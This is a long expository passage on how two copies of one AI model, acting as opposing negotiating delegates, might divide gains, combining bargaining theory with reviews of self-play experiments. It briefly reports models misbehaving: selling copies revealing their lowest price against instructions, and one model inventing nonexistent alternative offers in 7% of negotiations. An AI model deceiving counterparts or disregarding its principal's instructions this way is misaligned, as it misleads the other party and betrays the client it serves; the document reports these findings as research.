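Two equally skilled delegates can arrive at very unequal weights, because the weights here reflect their clients' finances rather than their skill at arguing. If we built each client's impatience into its utility function, we could even describe the same outcome as an ordinary Nash solution with equal weights.

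A's patience and its other offer are not enough to justify giving it 85. Patience matters when delay drives the firms to agree, and in that case an offer that merely stays open doesn't belong in the disagreement point. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues recommend setting the disagreement point at what the two sides would get if they stayed deadlocked. In a strike over wages, that is what each side earns during the strike. The table applies this principle to the pump deal. In the last column, B's discount rate is three times A's.

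| What happens while the firms haggle | A's payoff if equally patient | A's payoff if more patient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither earns anything, and A's other offer of 40 stays open | 50 | 75 |
| A earns licence income worth 40 in total if it never signs with B | 70 | 85 |
| An outside event is likely to end the talks soon and leave A with 40 | 70 | 70 |

In the last row, the firms agree because they fear losing the deal, and delay hardly matters to them, so their weights are nearly equal. When both fear of losing the deal and delay matter, the results fall in between. For instance, if the firms have the same discount rate and the talks end by accident at that rate, the disagreement point is (20, 0) and A gets 60.

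This partly settles whether the copies should start from (40, 0) or (0, 0). They could ask what A would be earning next month if they still hadn't agreed, and how likely the talks are to collapse before then. Both questions have factual answers, and two well-informed copies should agree on them.

### When offers take seconds

Rubinstein's game produces a single answer only if delay reduces the players' payoffs enough to affect their choices. Binmore and colleagues point out an exception when the players must divide a dollar in whole cents. If each round of delay reduces the dollar's value to both players by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium, because giving up a whole cent to avoid one more round is never worthwhile.

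They think this exception seldom matters in practice, but it could matter for AI delegates. At 3% a month, a minute's delay reduces the deal's value to B by less than a ten-thousandth of 1%. If the delegates exchange offers every minute and write contracts in whole units, neither would concede a unit merely to save a minute. Patience then no longer determines the division, which again depends on what the copies expect of each other. A deadline or a slow approval process would make delay matter again.

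### People use some advantages more than others

In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak review experiments in which people took turns making offers under different kinds of time pressure. In one, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each refusal, at a rate set separately for each player. The theory predicted that the first proposer would get 91% if much more patient than the other player, 60% if equally patient and 18% if much less patient. The average final offers were in the opposite order, and an equal split of the money explained the results much better than the theory did.

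In another experiment, players bargained over 30 shekels and paid a fixed fee for every round. One player's fee was 0.1 shekels and the other's was 2.5. In theory, the player with the lower fee gets everything, or nearly everything, however small the difference in fees. As players gained experience, the results generally matched this prediction.

In one experiment, pairs of players divided $20, with one player paying $2 per round and the other 10 cents. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing and still owing their fees. Quitting could only hurt the player who did it, so the option should have made no difference. But by their third turn as first mover, 70% of the low-fee players demanded at least 90% of the money when quitting was possible, compared with a quarter when it wasn't. The high-fee players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

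Zwick and Mak conjecture that the same person may be selfish or fair depending on the context, and that social norms determine which advantages people feel entitled to use. They also suspect that people miss the subtler advantages. The advantage is obvious when one side pays a fee of $2 and the other pays 10 cents, but working out the effect of different discount rates takes some algebra. Copies of a capable model would miss fewer of the advantages that take algebra to find, though they have presumably learned the norms from the same human writing. Self-play experiments would be needed to show whether they use their clients' advantages.

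### Threats

In a 1953 paper, Nash let the two sides choose the disagreement point themselves. Each side first commits to what it will do if they don't agree. They then divide the gains by the Nash solution, measured from the outcome those threats would produce. In this model, every equilibrium leads to the same division.

We can change the example to see what a threat can add. B can now earn 30 alone by making an older pump, A still has its other offer of 40, and together the firms can still earn 100. Splitting the gain over (40, 30) equally gives A 55 and B 45.

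Now suppose A owns a patent that the older pump may infringe. A lawsuit would cost A 10 and reduce B's no-deal payoff from 30 to 0. If A commits to sue unless they reach a deal, the disagreement point becomes (30, 0), and A gets 65 and B 35. A gains 10 without filing the lawsuit. When the two sides can pay each other in money, A's payoff depends on the difference between the two no-deal payoffs, so a threat helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

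B still does slightly better in this deal than it could alone, but it wouldn't under a harsher threat. If the lawsuit would also leave B with 40 in legal costs, the disagreement point would be (30, −40), and the Nash solution would give A 85 and B 15. B would sign, though it would get only half of what it would earn if A left it alone. Treutlein proves that using threats as the disagreement point can leave a player with less than it would get if everyone merely pursued their own interests.

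All of this assumes that A has bound itself to sue, because once the talks had failed, A would rather take its 40 than sue and end up with 30. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves like this. Those doubts may apply less to AI systems. DiGiovanni argues that advanced AI agents might make credible commitments that humans can't, for example because the other side can verify them with tools for inspecting a model's internals.

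DiGiovanni also describes a conditional commitment. An agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Two copies running this program would both settle for half, because neither gives in to a demand for everything and so neither could find such a proof. In the pump deal, they would still have to agree on what to halve. If both mean half of the whole, A would get less than the 60 it can earn elsewhere, so they fight, or at least make no deal. If both mean half of the gains, A gets 80.

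Copies that reason superrationally have a reason not to threaten each other when both sides have threats to make. If each delegate expects its twin to threaten whenever it does, and threats sometimes misfire, both clients do better when neither delegate threatens. This reason disappears when only A has a patent to threaten with. B's delegate then has no threat to give up, so A's delegate gains nothing from restraint unless it would want the same treatment in some other deal. Treutlein is unsure whether threats matter among reasoners who never communicate. They make no explicit threats, but they don't explicitly bargain either, and he still thinks bargaining theory may describe what they would do.

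An unused option can change the outcome for AI delegates even when nobody intends a threat. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used about 80,000 games between 13 language models to calculate which model each of two parties would choose as its delegate. A regulator sets the market's rules and tries to keep the division fair. In one case, the parties earn 0.49 and 0.50. Then a new model is released that would help the first party under the existing rules, so the regulator changes the rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, yet the parties now earn 0.52 and 0.46. Up to about three in ten of the cases where a release helped one party and hurt the other worked this way.

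### Choosing a rule before knowing which firm to serve

The delegates might be able to agree on a rule if they chose it before either knew its client. John Rawls called this device the veil of ignorance. Here, each copy expects to serve A or B with equal probability, and both must adopt the same rule. The shares below are derived for the pump deal and do not come from the bargaining literature.

If the copies care only about the average amount of money their client will get, they are indifferent between all efficient rules, because giving A *x* and B 100 − *x* averages 50 for any *x*. But they would reject any rule that loses deals. If a rule requires equal halves of the whole when A can earn 60 elsewhere, A leaves with 60 and B gets nothing, so the average is only 30.

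Suppose instead that they are averse to risk, so that losing ten units hurts more than gaining ten helps. They would then want the two possible payoffs to be as close together as A would accept. If utility is the square root of money, the average utility is 7.07 for a 50–50 split, 7.04 for 60–40, 6.92 for 70–30 and 6.71 for 80–20. When A can earn 40 elsewhere, it would accept 50, so they choose 50–50. When A can earn 60 elsewhere, they choose 60–40, the most even split A would accept. Any degree of risk aversion leads to these same divisions, which are also the ones the deal-me-out rule gives.

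The two arguments agree even though the strategic argument for deal-me-out doesn't involve fairness and the argument from the veil doesn't involve delay. But the veil's result depends on what the copies are cautious about. If they care about how much their client gains over no deal, and not about the final amount, the same reasoning makes the two gains as equal as possible. The split is then 70 and 30 with an outside option of 40, and 80 and 20 with one of 60. So before the veil can settle whether A's 40 counts, the copies have to decide whether the client at risk is the one who ends up with little or the one who gains little.

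A delegate would also need a reason to be risk-averse. The two firms in the example value every unit of money equally, so a delegate that cared only about their interests would be indifferent between the efficient rules. It would prefer 50–50 only if it had some other reason, such as a general concern for whoever gets the smaller share.

### Must a loyal delegate use its client's power?

In reality, each delegate has already read its instructions. A's delegate knows that it works for A, and A could fairly ask why it followed a rule that suited B. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should keep to the policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation, a view called updateless decision theory. DiGiovanni treats resolving to follow such a theory as itself a commitment, and A might object to its delegate making one.

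The case for using bargaining power is that the 40 is as real as the 100, since A's manager could take it with a phone call. If A earns licence income during the talks, a competent human negotiator should be able to get about 70, and more if B is short of cash. A delegate that settles for 50 has given B 20 that its client could have had. A would be right to look for another delegate or to instruct this one in writing to hold out, and such instructions can themselves be a source of power.

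Loyalty does not always require a higher demand, though. If the other manufacturer's offer merely stays open, A gets about 50 in the strategic analysis, and a well-informed twin would recognise a demand for 70 as a bluff. A's delegate loses nothing by leaving the 40 out of its argument, as long as it never accepts less than 40. In this case, loyalty conflicts with an equal split much less than it seems to.

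The conflict is real when A's position would get it more than half. Suppose A can comfortably wait six months and B can't pay its staff next month. A shared rule might ignore this kind of power. A company that is sometimes the strong side and sometimes the weak one could accept such a rule, because it recovers in some deals what it gives up in others and avoids the risk of having to bargain in a bad month. A company that is always in the strong position has no such reason and would do better with a different model. So a model that followed this rule would tend to lose the clients whose power the rule restrains, unless something else held them to it.

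DiGiovanni suggests that copies might ignore bargaining power if their developer wrote strong norms of impartiality into the published specification of how the model should behave, in a form that outsiders can check. Clients on both sides would then know how their delegates would bargain, so A's delegate would not be deceiving A by declining to exploit B's cash problem. A might not want to hire such a delegate, though.

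The loyalty argument is strongest for outside options and weakest for threats. If A has an outside option that beats the proposed deal, A would be foolish to sign. Patience is an ordinary feature of a client's position, and most people accept that someone in a hurry pays more. But threatening to sue only to frighten B creates a disadvantage for B that didn't exist before, and a delegate could reasonably refuse to do it while still working hard for A.

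Copies can reason identically wherever they draw these lines. All three rules in the first table satisfy anonymity, because swapping the two clients' positions would swap their payoffs. A loses the benefit of its 40 only if both copies follow a rule that leaves out the 40, and two quite different negotiators could choose that rule too.

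## How have copies of one language model divided the gains in experiments?

Theory doesn't determine which rule two copies share for dividing the gains, so researchers have to test it by making a model bargain with itself, which they call *self-play*. Most self-play experiments give neither side an obvious advantage, so they are a good test of whether two copies treat their clients alike.

### A supply contract

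Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. In the main 2,160, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had each made three of the nine.

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it at $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total price. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, which can include messages, for up to ten rounds. If they never agree, both earn nothing. Each round of delay reduces the deal's value to each side, at rates both agents know.

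The quantity sets the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. Suppose demand is high and the buyer orders 80 units. If demand follows a bell curve, the buyer sells about 76 of them on average and takes in about $4,560. The units cost $2,400 to make, so the surplus is about $2,160. A payment of $3,480 gives each side half of the surplus. At $3,700 the buyer gets about 40%, and at $3,050 it gets about 70%.

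A buyer with high demand may gain by posing as one with low demand, because the seller may then settle for less. Liang and Xu therefore compare the results with the game's *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs after every move. In this equilibrium, if the seller opens, it offers a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer refuses, which reveals its demand, and its counteroffer settles the deal in the second round. If the buyer opens, the two agree in the first round. Deals take 1.25 rounds on average.

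The copies agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and, leaving aside the cost of delay, realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took nearly three rounds on average. When the selling copy made the first offer, it proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and suited neither. The three weakest models also signed contracts that lost money for one of the clients in 19.2% of cases, while the three flagships never signed such a contract.

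The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus when each model played itself.

| Company | Flagship | Middle tier | Weakest tier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% | 49.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70.3% |

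The most extreme split was Qwen3-Max's, whose selling copy kept less than a tenth of the surplus. The average across all nine models was 53.5%, close to an equal split, but hardly any of the models were near that average.

Liang and Xu used four combinations of patience, and the buyer was less patient than the seller in two of them and more patient in only one. If the seller had known the demand, Rubinstein's formula, averaged over the four combinations and over who opens, would give the buyer about 43%. OpenAI's 40% is close to that, Google's 50% is a little higher, and Alibaba's 70% is much higher. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay in another 540 negotiations, the three companies stayed in the same order.

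### Haggling over a price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a simpler experiment in which the agents negotiated only the price. Five models bargained over 600 product listings, 400 of which allowed a deal that benefited both sides. Each agent knew only its own price limit, and the seller always posted the first price. When DeepSeek-V3 played itself, the buyer got 48.5% of the gains and the seller 51.5%. When o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, played itself, the buyer got 32.3% and the seller 67.7%.

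The prompts advised both sides to open aggressively and concede slowly. When selling, o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. The copy of o3 that was buying had the same weights and advice, but it did not fully offset the effect of that opening price.

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeated Yale's announcement of a study of five leading models that it did not name. The counts match those of this experiment, which economists at Yale and a colleague at Tsinghua University wrote up in April. It is almost certainly the same study, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

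Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two instances of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, haggle over an item. The seller's cost and the buyer's value each ranged from $1,000 to $1,900, and neither side knew the other's figure. When a deal could benefit both, the copies reached one about 92% of the time. On average, the price differed from the midpoint between cost and value by about 8.7% of the gap between them, which corresponds to a split of roughly 59 to 41.

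Copies in a third experiment ended much further from the middle. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each play both sides of a house sale 100 times. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each side knew only its own limit, but both saw an asking price of $240,000 and the prices of similar homes nearby. People who had played the same scenario in an earlier experiment settled at a median of $230,000, exactly halfway between the two limits.

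| Who bargained | Median price | Seller's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The selling copies of several models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, while the buying copies held to about $225,000. When the agents could exchange only numbers, no model's median moved by more than $500. The sellers may have revealed too much because developers train assistants to volunteer useful information, although Shah and colleagues did not test this. GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

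### Why identical copies divide unequally

Two copies of a model can behave very differently when one is assigned to buy and the other to sell. The model is trained on a great deal of text about how buyers and sellers talk, and its developer's later training affects how it acts in each role. None of this training ensures that it bargains equally well in both.

Liang and Xu's results rule out some other explanations. Opening the negotiation barely helped, since buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. Giving GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget shortened its negotiations but did not detectably change the split. Persuasive language wasn't the main cause, because the companies stayed in the same order when agents could send only numerical offers. But it did matter for some models, such as GPT-5-mini, whose buying copy got 51.3% without messages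 and 41.9% with them.

The structure of the game could explain a tilt that all nine models share, but not why the companies' models differ, because they all played the same game with the same prompts. Only the buyer has private information and has to estimate sales under uncertain demand, while the seller just checks that the payment covers its costs. The two roles also had different, though matching, prompts. Liang and Xu therefore present the shares as behaviour under one set of prompts and do not claim to know what in training produced them. They reject the idea that training on human feedback makes models generous to buyers in general, since that should have pushed all three companies' models the same way.

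The models' bargaining styles are more informative. In games against other companies' models, Qwen3-Max mostly sold by passively answering offers with its cost plus a margin. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. Two copies that both open with demands as high as Gemini-3-Pro's can meet near the middle. A seller that starts from its own costs makes no comparable demand to offset a buyer's high one, which would explain how Qwen3-Max's buying copy got 91.4%.

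Training can give a model a habit that it shows in only one role. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train models with 12 billion and 31 billion parameters as sellers. The trained sellers gained more than untrained ones. At the lower of two learning rates, the buyers' losses equaled 88% and 93% of the sellers' improvement, and joint gains did not detectably change. At the higher rate, which was three times as high, the buyers' losses were about half of the sellers' improvement, and joint gains rose. A developer that trained a model mostly in one role could therefore unintentionally tilt bargaining between its copies toward that role, although this doesn't show that any commercial model got its tilt that way.

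Instructions may correct such habits less than we might expect. When Anthropic re-ran its book market with different Claude models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

These habits can change from one kind of deal to another, however. GPT-4o-mini's buying copy got 39.8% of the surplus in the supply-contract experiment and all of it in the house-sale experiment. The Gemini models were close to even on average in the supply contract, but an older Gemini model favoured the seller heavily when both sides knew each other's limits. The tilt seems to depend on the combination of model, role and kind of deal, so a client who learned that a model favours sellers in one market would know little about how it behaves in another.

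### Copies that know both limits

In all the results so far, at least one side lacked some of the other's figures. In the pump deal, both delegates know what the deal is worth to each firm. Having this kind of information made copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra worse at finding the midpoint, though one might expect it to help.

Deng and colleagues told both copies the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and still had the seller open the bargaining. The seller got about 63% of the gains when the prompts told both sides to be patient, and about 78% when the prompts described both as busy and keen to close quickly. When both were in a hurry but only the buyer knew both the seller's cost and the buyer's value, they split the gains about equally.

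The advantage of making the first offer fits Rubinstein's theory, in which the first proposer gains more when both sides are less patient. Deng and colleagues used the prices to estimate how impatient the copies were. They found that even the "patient" copies acted as if each further offer reduced the remaining value by 41%, and the busy ones as if it reduced it by 72%. Such large losses are implausible for agents exchanging short messages. A high first offer may instead have pulled the price up, as it often does with people.

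Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran same-model pairs of ten more recent models. The seller's cost and the buyer's value lay between 20 and 100, and the agents exchanged two, four or six messages. In one condition, the agents knew only that some price would benefit both. In another, both knew the exact cost and value. The researchers scored each negotiation by

4 × (buyer's gain) × (seller's gain) / (surplus)².

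If the buyer gets a fraction *s* of the surplus, the score is 4*s*(1 − *s*). An equal split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and a failed negotiation scores 0.

| Average score with up to six messages | Knew only that a deal was possible | Knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains symmetrically when both copies had exact information. Grok 4.7 was at the other extreme, with a score of 0.17. If every pair had agreed on the same split, that score would mean a division of about 96 to 4. Many failed negotiations could also lower the score, since each counts as zero, but Erdogan and colleagues report that exact information made Grok 4.7's agreements themselves less balanced.

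The rules may explain this. The last message can only accept or reject, so with six messages the agent that starts also makes the final offer, in the fifth. If the other side refuses, both get nothing. A starter that knows both sides' limits can therefore offer almost nothing, and under standard game theory the other side should accept. A starter that knows only that a deal is possible can't tell how little it can offer. With exact information, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 made more balanced proposals at some point but ended with less balanced outcomes. This would happen if one copy rejected those proposals and waited to make its final offer, though the scores alone can't confirm that it did.

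If this explanation is right, Grok 4.7's copies used a kind of bargaining power that Claude Opus 5.5's copies did not, although both models knew the same rules. GPT-6 Sol's copies did better with exact information. So the newer models behave differently from the older ones, but they differ from one another at least as much as the older ones did.

Copies also missed profitable trades when they couldn't talk. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' games, three buyers and three sellers, all instances of one model, each submitted a single price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The agents knew either how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked or the exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5's copies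 realised 94.6% of the maximum gains when they knew the rankings but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact figures, sellers asked for more, and buyers bid below the asking prices even where both would have profited from a trade.

This resembles the demand game with identical delegates. A buyer with a value of 80 and a seller with a cost of 40 would always trade if both wrote down 60. If the copies had reliably expected each other to choose the midpoint, they should have traded more when they knew the exact figures, but they traded less. The comparison is imperfect, because with six traders an agent may not know which partner it will get. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains evenly when its copies could talk, so those even splits may depend more on the conversation than on a shared expectation.

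### How much there is to divide

When a negotiation covers several terms, the two sides can increase the surplus by each giving way on the terms they care less about. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested this with a scenario from business-school negotiation courses in which an employer and a candidate negotiate a job offer. Thirteen models each played both sides 20 times, and the researchers compared them with 23 pairs of business students.

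The students realised 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. GPT-5 playing itself realised 96.0%, significantly more than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 realised 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 75.4%, both significantly less. Zhu and colleagues then added software that prompted each copy to keep track of what the other side wanted and to plan each round. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 86.0%, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. Evidently, a delegate does not know what the other client wants just because it is a copy of the other side's delegate, since it had to work to find out.

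These figures measure the total gains, not how the copies shared them. A pair that realised 96% of the surplus could have divided it equally or given nearly all of it to the employer. The thirteen models were also screened from an initial 326, and one test was to complete this same scenario in self-play, so the results provide little evidence about models that can't reliably finish a deal.

More information doesn't always increase the total either. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of a model trade quantities of two goods that each copy valued differently. When the copies learned each other's exact values instead of only which good the other preferred, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, and its copies made more counteroffers that raised their own gain while reducing the total. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, but Claude Sonnet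 5's total gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. A model that already trades well seems to use exact values partly to claim more, while one that trades badly seems to use them to find better trades, though not every model fits this pattern.

### Outside options and time pressure

Shah and colleagues then changed the balance of power in the house sale by rewriting the prompts. One or both sides now had a strong or a weak alternative if the talks failed, along with low or high time pressure. The limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and similar homes nearby.

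| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

A stronger seller should get at least as high a price as a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini settled at the seller's limit in all six situations, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at the buyer's limit in five. With GPT-o4-mini, the weak seller did far better than the strong one, and the strong buyer paid the most it could. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed a sensible pattern, and only for buyers. A strong buyer paid $230,000 and a weak buyer $233,800, but the seller's strength made no difference.

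Background details affected the price more than power did. Without the description of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every situation. For GPT-4.1-mini, adding the description raised the price by $5,000 to $8,800, while changes in power moved it by at most $3,800.

Two well-informed copies following the deal-me-out rule would also ignore a weak outside option, so an unresponsive split isn't always a mistake. But copies that followed this rule would have settled near the middle, and these mostly settled at one end or the other. They appear to have aimed for a price that their clients' circumstances hardly affected.

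The design has limits that matter for the pump deal. Each situation changed the alternative and the time pressure together, so the results don't separate their effects. Each delegate was also told only its own side's position, whereas the pump delegates know both. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but all four models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, too close in size and age to support much of a claim about progress.

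### Patience

Liang and Xu found that the split responded much more clearly to bargaining power. When a dollar in the next round was worth 40 cents to the buyer and 90 cents to the seller, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, and the buying copies got 40.2%. When these values were swapped, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 91%, and the buying copies got 70.9%.

The weaker side did worse, but by much less than theory predicts. Moving from one situation to the other shifted the equilibrium share by 78 percentage points but the copies' share by only 31. In the extreme situations, all nine models split the gains more equally than the equilibrium does. The copies seem to have compromised between using the client's patience and dividing equally, and experimenters have often found similar caution in people. The results could also mean that the copies understood that patience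 helps but could not work out how much.

Patience accounts for about 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's four main factors explain. The model's tier, the level of demand and who opened account for the rest. But the four factors together explain only about 15% of all the variation, so knowing how patient both sides are would give a client little idea of how a particular negotiation between two copies would end.

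Copies also did not always gain from patience. Liang and Xu kept the seller patient and varied how patient the buyer's prompt said the buyer was. Five of the nine models earned more for a patient buyer when the prompt understated its patience. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, more patience always raises a bargainer's share. With GPT-4o-mini the difference was 278, on deals with a possible surplus of roughly 960 or 2,160. Patient sellers did best on average with all nine models when the prompt stated their patience correctly.

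The split followed patience in this experiment but hardly followed outside options and time pressure in the house sale, which may be partly because the agents received different kinds of information. Liang and Xu gave both agents an exact formula and both sides' discount factors, which a model can put into a calculation, while Shah and colleagues gave each agent a description of its own situation. The models also differed, but that can't fully explain the results, because the weakest tier in the supply contract, which includes GPT-4o-mini, also responded to patience. If the form of the information matters this much, a client with a strong position should probably describe it to its delegate with a number. Liang and Xu did not test cases where one side's patience is secret, and they set both outside options to zero, so their results don't show how copies would treat A's offer of 40.

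### Habit or reasoning about a twin

None of these experiments separates the effect of habits the copies share from the effect of a model reasoning that it faces a copy of itself. Separating them would require a test that keeps the same model on both sides and changes only what the prompt says about the other agent.

Liang and Xu also paired different models, as did the Yale economists, but switching the model changes both who the other side is and how it bargains. A different split in a mixed pair could result just from the new partner making tougher offers.

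The results so far look more like habit than reasoning about a twin. GPT-4o-mini's copies favoured sellers of goods and buyers of houses. Habits learned from different kinds of text could easily produce that pattern, but it is hard to see how reasoning about a twin would. The evidence isn't conclusive, because correlated reasoners can also sustain a lopsided division if each expects it.

These experiments also don't test which rule copies follow when both know about an outside option. Researchers could test this with the pump deal by telling both copies all the numbers, changing only what the other manufacturer offers A, and repeating the negotiation a few hundred times at each value, with each copy opening half the time. Splitting the gains equally, deal-me-out and splitting the whole equally predict different results when A's other offer rises from 40 to 60, so the outcomes would show which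 rule, if any, the copies follow.

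## Which principal gains when both sides use the same model?

Whether a client gains or loses from a shared model depends on what would have happened otherwise. The two firms might have bargained for themselves, or each might have used a different company's model. Suppose the copies give A 50 in the pump deal. If A's own negotiator would have got 70, A has lost 20. If A would otherwise have used a weaker model that settled for 45, A has gained 5.

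### If the firms had bargained for themselves

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and without a deal A would get 40 and B nothing. The surplus from a deal is then 60. If human negotiators would have split that surplus equally, giving A 70 and B 30, copies that do the same change nothing. Copies that instead split the whole 100 equally move 20 from A to B, so B gets 50 of the surplus and A gets 10.

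How much A loses from an equal split of the whole depends on what it would otherwise have got. If the other manufacturer's offer merely stays open during the talks, A would get only about 50 under the strategic analysis anyway, so it loses nothing. If A earns licence income during the talks and can also wait more easily than B, it might have got 85, so it loses 35.

People do not always press such advantages. The students in Paris and Tokyo who divided virtual hens most often agreed on equal money, so two managers might have agreed on 50 each without AI. Clients whose negotiators are good enough to get the 70 have the most to lose.

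People also miss deals that would have helped both sides. Suppose human negotiators agree half the time, with 70 for A and 30 for B, and otherwise A takes its 40 and B gets nothing. On average, A gets 55 and B gets 15. If copies always split the whole equally, A would get 5 less and B would get 35 more, with 25 of that 35 coming from deals that people would have missed. If copies always split the gains from the deal equally, each firm would get 15 more.

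It is unclear how much of this waste AI models avoid. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), each player held coloured chips with private values and traded to make their holdings worth more. Agents running on GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible surplus and people captured 59%, although they bargained in quite different ways. Delay can also reduce the gains. The copies in Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment lost 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus this way, because the researchers put a steep cost on each round. Two agents that settle within minutes would lose almost nothing.

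### When half is good enough for A

Suppose A can either accept an equal split of the whole or bargain hard. Hard bargaining yields 70 with probability *p*. Otherwise the talks fail and A takes its 40. On average, A gets

70*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 30*p*,

which is less than 50 only when *p* is below one third. A should therefore bargain hard unless it expects to fail more than two times in three. Failure costs A only 10 compared with the equal split, while success is worth an extra 20.

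The threshold depends heavily on A's outside option. If A can earn *a* elsewhere, an equal split of the gains gives it 50 + *a*/2. A then prefers a guaranteed 50 when *p* is below (50 − *a*)/(50 − *a*/2).

| What A can earn elsewhere | A's payoff if the gains are split equally | A prefers the sure 50 if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 40 | 70 | 33% |
| 45 | 72.5 | 18% |
| 50 or more | 75 or more | never |

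A client with a weak outside option has little to gain by holding out for its value and much to lose if the talks fail. The reverse is true for a client with a strong outside option, who is the most likely to reject a model that ignores outside options. Risk aversion makes little difference here. If A's utility were the square root of its money, the threshold in the pump deal would rise only from 33% to about 37%.

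The calculation also assumes that a refused demand ends the talks. If half of A's failed attempts still end in a 50–50 deal, the threshold falls to 20%. In the chip-trading experiment, simple statistical agents proposed highly self-interested trades, which the other players often refused. The agents still did better than people and language models, capturing up to 80% of the possible surplus. Evidently a refusal didn't end their chances, and a negotiation by text message is probably more like that experiment than like a single take-it-or-leave-it demand.

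### Firmer instructions

A would get only 40 by leaving the deal. If it wants more than 50, it can keep the same model and, for example, instruct its delegate to refuse anything below 70. B could tell its own delegate to refuse anything below 50. Suppose that neither firm knows the other's instructions, that the copies split the whole equally if neither firm sets a minimum, and that a delegate without a minimum accepts any deal that beats no deal. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

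| | B sets no minimum | B's minimum is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A sets no minimum | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A's minimum is 70 | 70, 30 | 40, 0 |

A faces the same choice as before, except that *p* is now the chance that B has set no minimum. A should set its minimum if that chance is above one third. B never gains from a secret minimum, because if A has set none, B gets 50 anyway, and if A has set one, B gets nothing instead of 30. B's minimum helps only if A learns of it before writing its own instructions, because A would then accept 50 rather than end up with 40. A well-placed client can easily exploit a model that splits the whole equally by default, as long as the model's copies follow instructions and give way when the other side's instructions are firm.

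The evidence on whether firm instructions work is mixed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations from a competition at MIT. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and differed only in their instructions, which 253 people had written. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, and the researchers also measured dominance.

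Dominant agents got more from the deals they made, and warm agents got less. But warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. A client who asks for toughness may therefore get a larger share of fewer deals. A faces the same trade-off in choosing whether to hold out for 70. These results are correlations, since people chose their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better instructions in other respects.

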